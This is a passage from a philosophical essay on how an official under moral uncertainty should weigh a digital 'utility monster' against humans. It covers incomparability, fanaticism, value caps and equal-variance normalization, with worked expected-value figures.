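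Open Philanthropy planned to do something similar with its grants, by setting separate budgets for views that favour animals, living humans and the long-term future. An official who followed this approach might give the monster about a tenth of a divisible resource instead of all of it. Karnofsky would also forgo a modest, ordinary benefit by one view's standards for an unusually good opportunity by another's. That would help a monster that occasionally needed something badly. It would help Nozick's monster less, because that monster gains enormously from even a tiny share, so none of its opportunities is unusual.

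### Credence that no exchange rate exists

So far the official has been sure that some exchange rate exists. Suppose she now has 50% credence that there is none, 45% credence in a rate of 1 and 5% credence in a rate of 1,000. She measures everything in human units.

She could ignore the possibility that there is no rate, on the grounds that it gives her no reason to prefer either option. Her remaining credences are in the same proportions as before, so the monster's expected gain is again 100.9. It would still be 100.9 if she were 99.99% confident that human and digital welfare are incomparable. Denying comparability would then protect the humans only if she were completely certain that the two are incomparable.

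Someone who gives any weight to the possibility that welfare can't be compared between people can't complete an expected-value calculation, because there is no number to enter for that possibility. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends averaging across moral theories only where quantitative comparisons between them are possible, since the average is otherwise undefined. This would cause trouble even in ordinary cases, since a doctor with the slightest doubt about whether people's welfare is comparable could no longer say that treating Bob's severed artery has higher expected value than treating Jeff's papercut.

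Even a small credence in incomparability can stop someone from ranking two options, a problem that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call "infectious incomparability" in *Moral Uncertainty*. They imagine someone who is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a view on which no two people's welfare can be compared. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. One way to handle the second view is to try every set of numbers consistent with it, and to rank one option above another only if it does better on all of them. One such set gives the headache a value of a trillion and the hundred lives a value of 1. Even at 0.01% credence, the headache then counts for 100 million, while the lives count for only about a million, almost all of it from utilitarianism. Other sets favour the lives, so neither option ranks above the other.

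Incomparability spreads this far only because the numbers for both sides can vary without limit. Suppose we fix the humans' total gain at 10 and let the monster's gain be any positive number if there is no exchange rate. The official's 50% credence in comparability contributes at least 0.5 × 100.9 = 50.45 to the monster's expected gain, so the monster is ahead however we fill the gap. (If we fix the monster's unit instead, the humans are ahead however we fill the gap.)

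MacAskill and colleagues' own solution is to give both views the same variance before averaging them. The incomparable view then has too little credence to stop the person from saving the hundred lives. The table applies each approach to the monster, assuming throughout that a rate of 1 is nine times as likely as a rate of 1,000. The equal-variance calculation also includes the option of giving the resource to nobody.

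| How the official treats the possibility that there is no exchange rate | Credence in comparability needed to favour the monster |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Anything above 0% |
| Tries every rate, with the human unit fixed | Above about 10% |
| Tries every set of numbers, with equal variance | Above about 51% |
| Tries every set of numbers, with neither unit fixed | 100% |

An official who is confident enough that welfare is incomparable can avoid concluding that the monster should get the resource, unless she ignores the possibility of incomparability. But if she avoids that conclusion this way, neither option ranks above the other, so she still has no utilitarian reason to give the resource to the humans.

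Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that averages across moral theories are undefined even on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. Aboodi discusses Carr's proposal to assign credences directly to hypotheses about how valuable each option is, which is meant to avoid comparing theories. But the official would then need a scale of value that covered both the monster's gain and the humans', and she doubts that there is one.

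A sceptic such as Robbins might object to the whole procedure. Karnofsky notes that some people favour humans because they distrust explicit estimates of how much animals count. He adds that it begs the question to answer them by assigning their view a probability and using it in such an estimate. Robbins could make the same objection to using the official's credences, but he would still have to tell her what to do with the resource.

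### Limiting improbable high stakes

Larger exchange rates make the monster's claim harder to resist. A one-in-a-million credence that its unit is worth a trillion human units adds a million human units to its expected gain, and the official can hardly rule this out. Tomasik gives an example without digital minds, in which a person with 0.00001% more neurons than anyone else would outweigh all other humans combined if moral weight grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Someone who gave this theory even a tiny credence might have to treat an ordinary person as a utility monster.

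MacAskill and colleagues call the same difficulty fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but has a small credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he maximises expected value, he must let the ten people die. MacAskill and colleagues reject the suggestion that he give the theory zero credence, since he can imagine evidence that would support it. They add that fanaticism also arises without moral uncertainty, for example if there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. They know of no wholly satisfactory solution.

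People can have reasons other than protecting humans from a monster to limit the influence of tiny probabilities. St. Jules considers the possibility that a brain contains many separate conscious systems, whose number grows extremely quickly with the number of neurons. This could give humans far more weight than smaller-brained animals. He thinks it would be too fanatical to prioritise humans because of such a small probability, so in his case the limit works against humans.

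However, ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't help when the official has 10% credence in a rate of 1,000. To exclude that possibility, she would have to ignore 10% risks generally, including a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse.

She could instead cap the value of any option. If no gain counted for more than 90 human units, the monster's expected gain would be 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.9, slightly less than the humans' 10. But if the cap also applied to saving lives, with each life counting as one unit, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people would count for only 9, so it would be better to save ten people for certain. A much higher cap would avoid this result, but would also make the monster's expected gain larger than the humans'. MacAskill and colleagues object that caps on total value also make the right choice depend on what has happened in the past, and give bizarre recommendations when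 the total is close to the cap.

Another reply applies the zero-one rule to the official's hypotheses instead of to the beings. Tomasik tries this with the elephants, scoring outcomes under each moral view from 0 if nobody gets help to 1 if everyone does. Giving the resource to the monster then scores 1,000/1,010 if the rate is 1,000 and 1/11 if the rate is 1, for a probability-weighted average of about 0.18. Giving it to the humans scores about 0.82. The more likely hypothesis determines the choice because the stakes are no longer higher under the less likely one.

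Equal scaling may be a fair way to treat rival moral theories, and someone could adopt it for reasons unrelated to utility monsters. But it is a poor way to treat rival factual hypotheses. An official deciding whether to build a flood wall shouldn't treat a forecast of ten deaths and a forecast of ten thousand as if equally much were at stake. Using equal scaling would be the same mistake if the doubt is about how much pleasure the monster feels.
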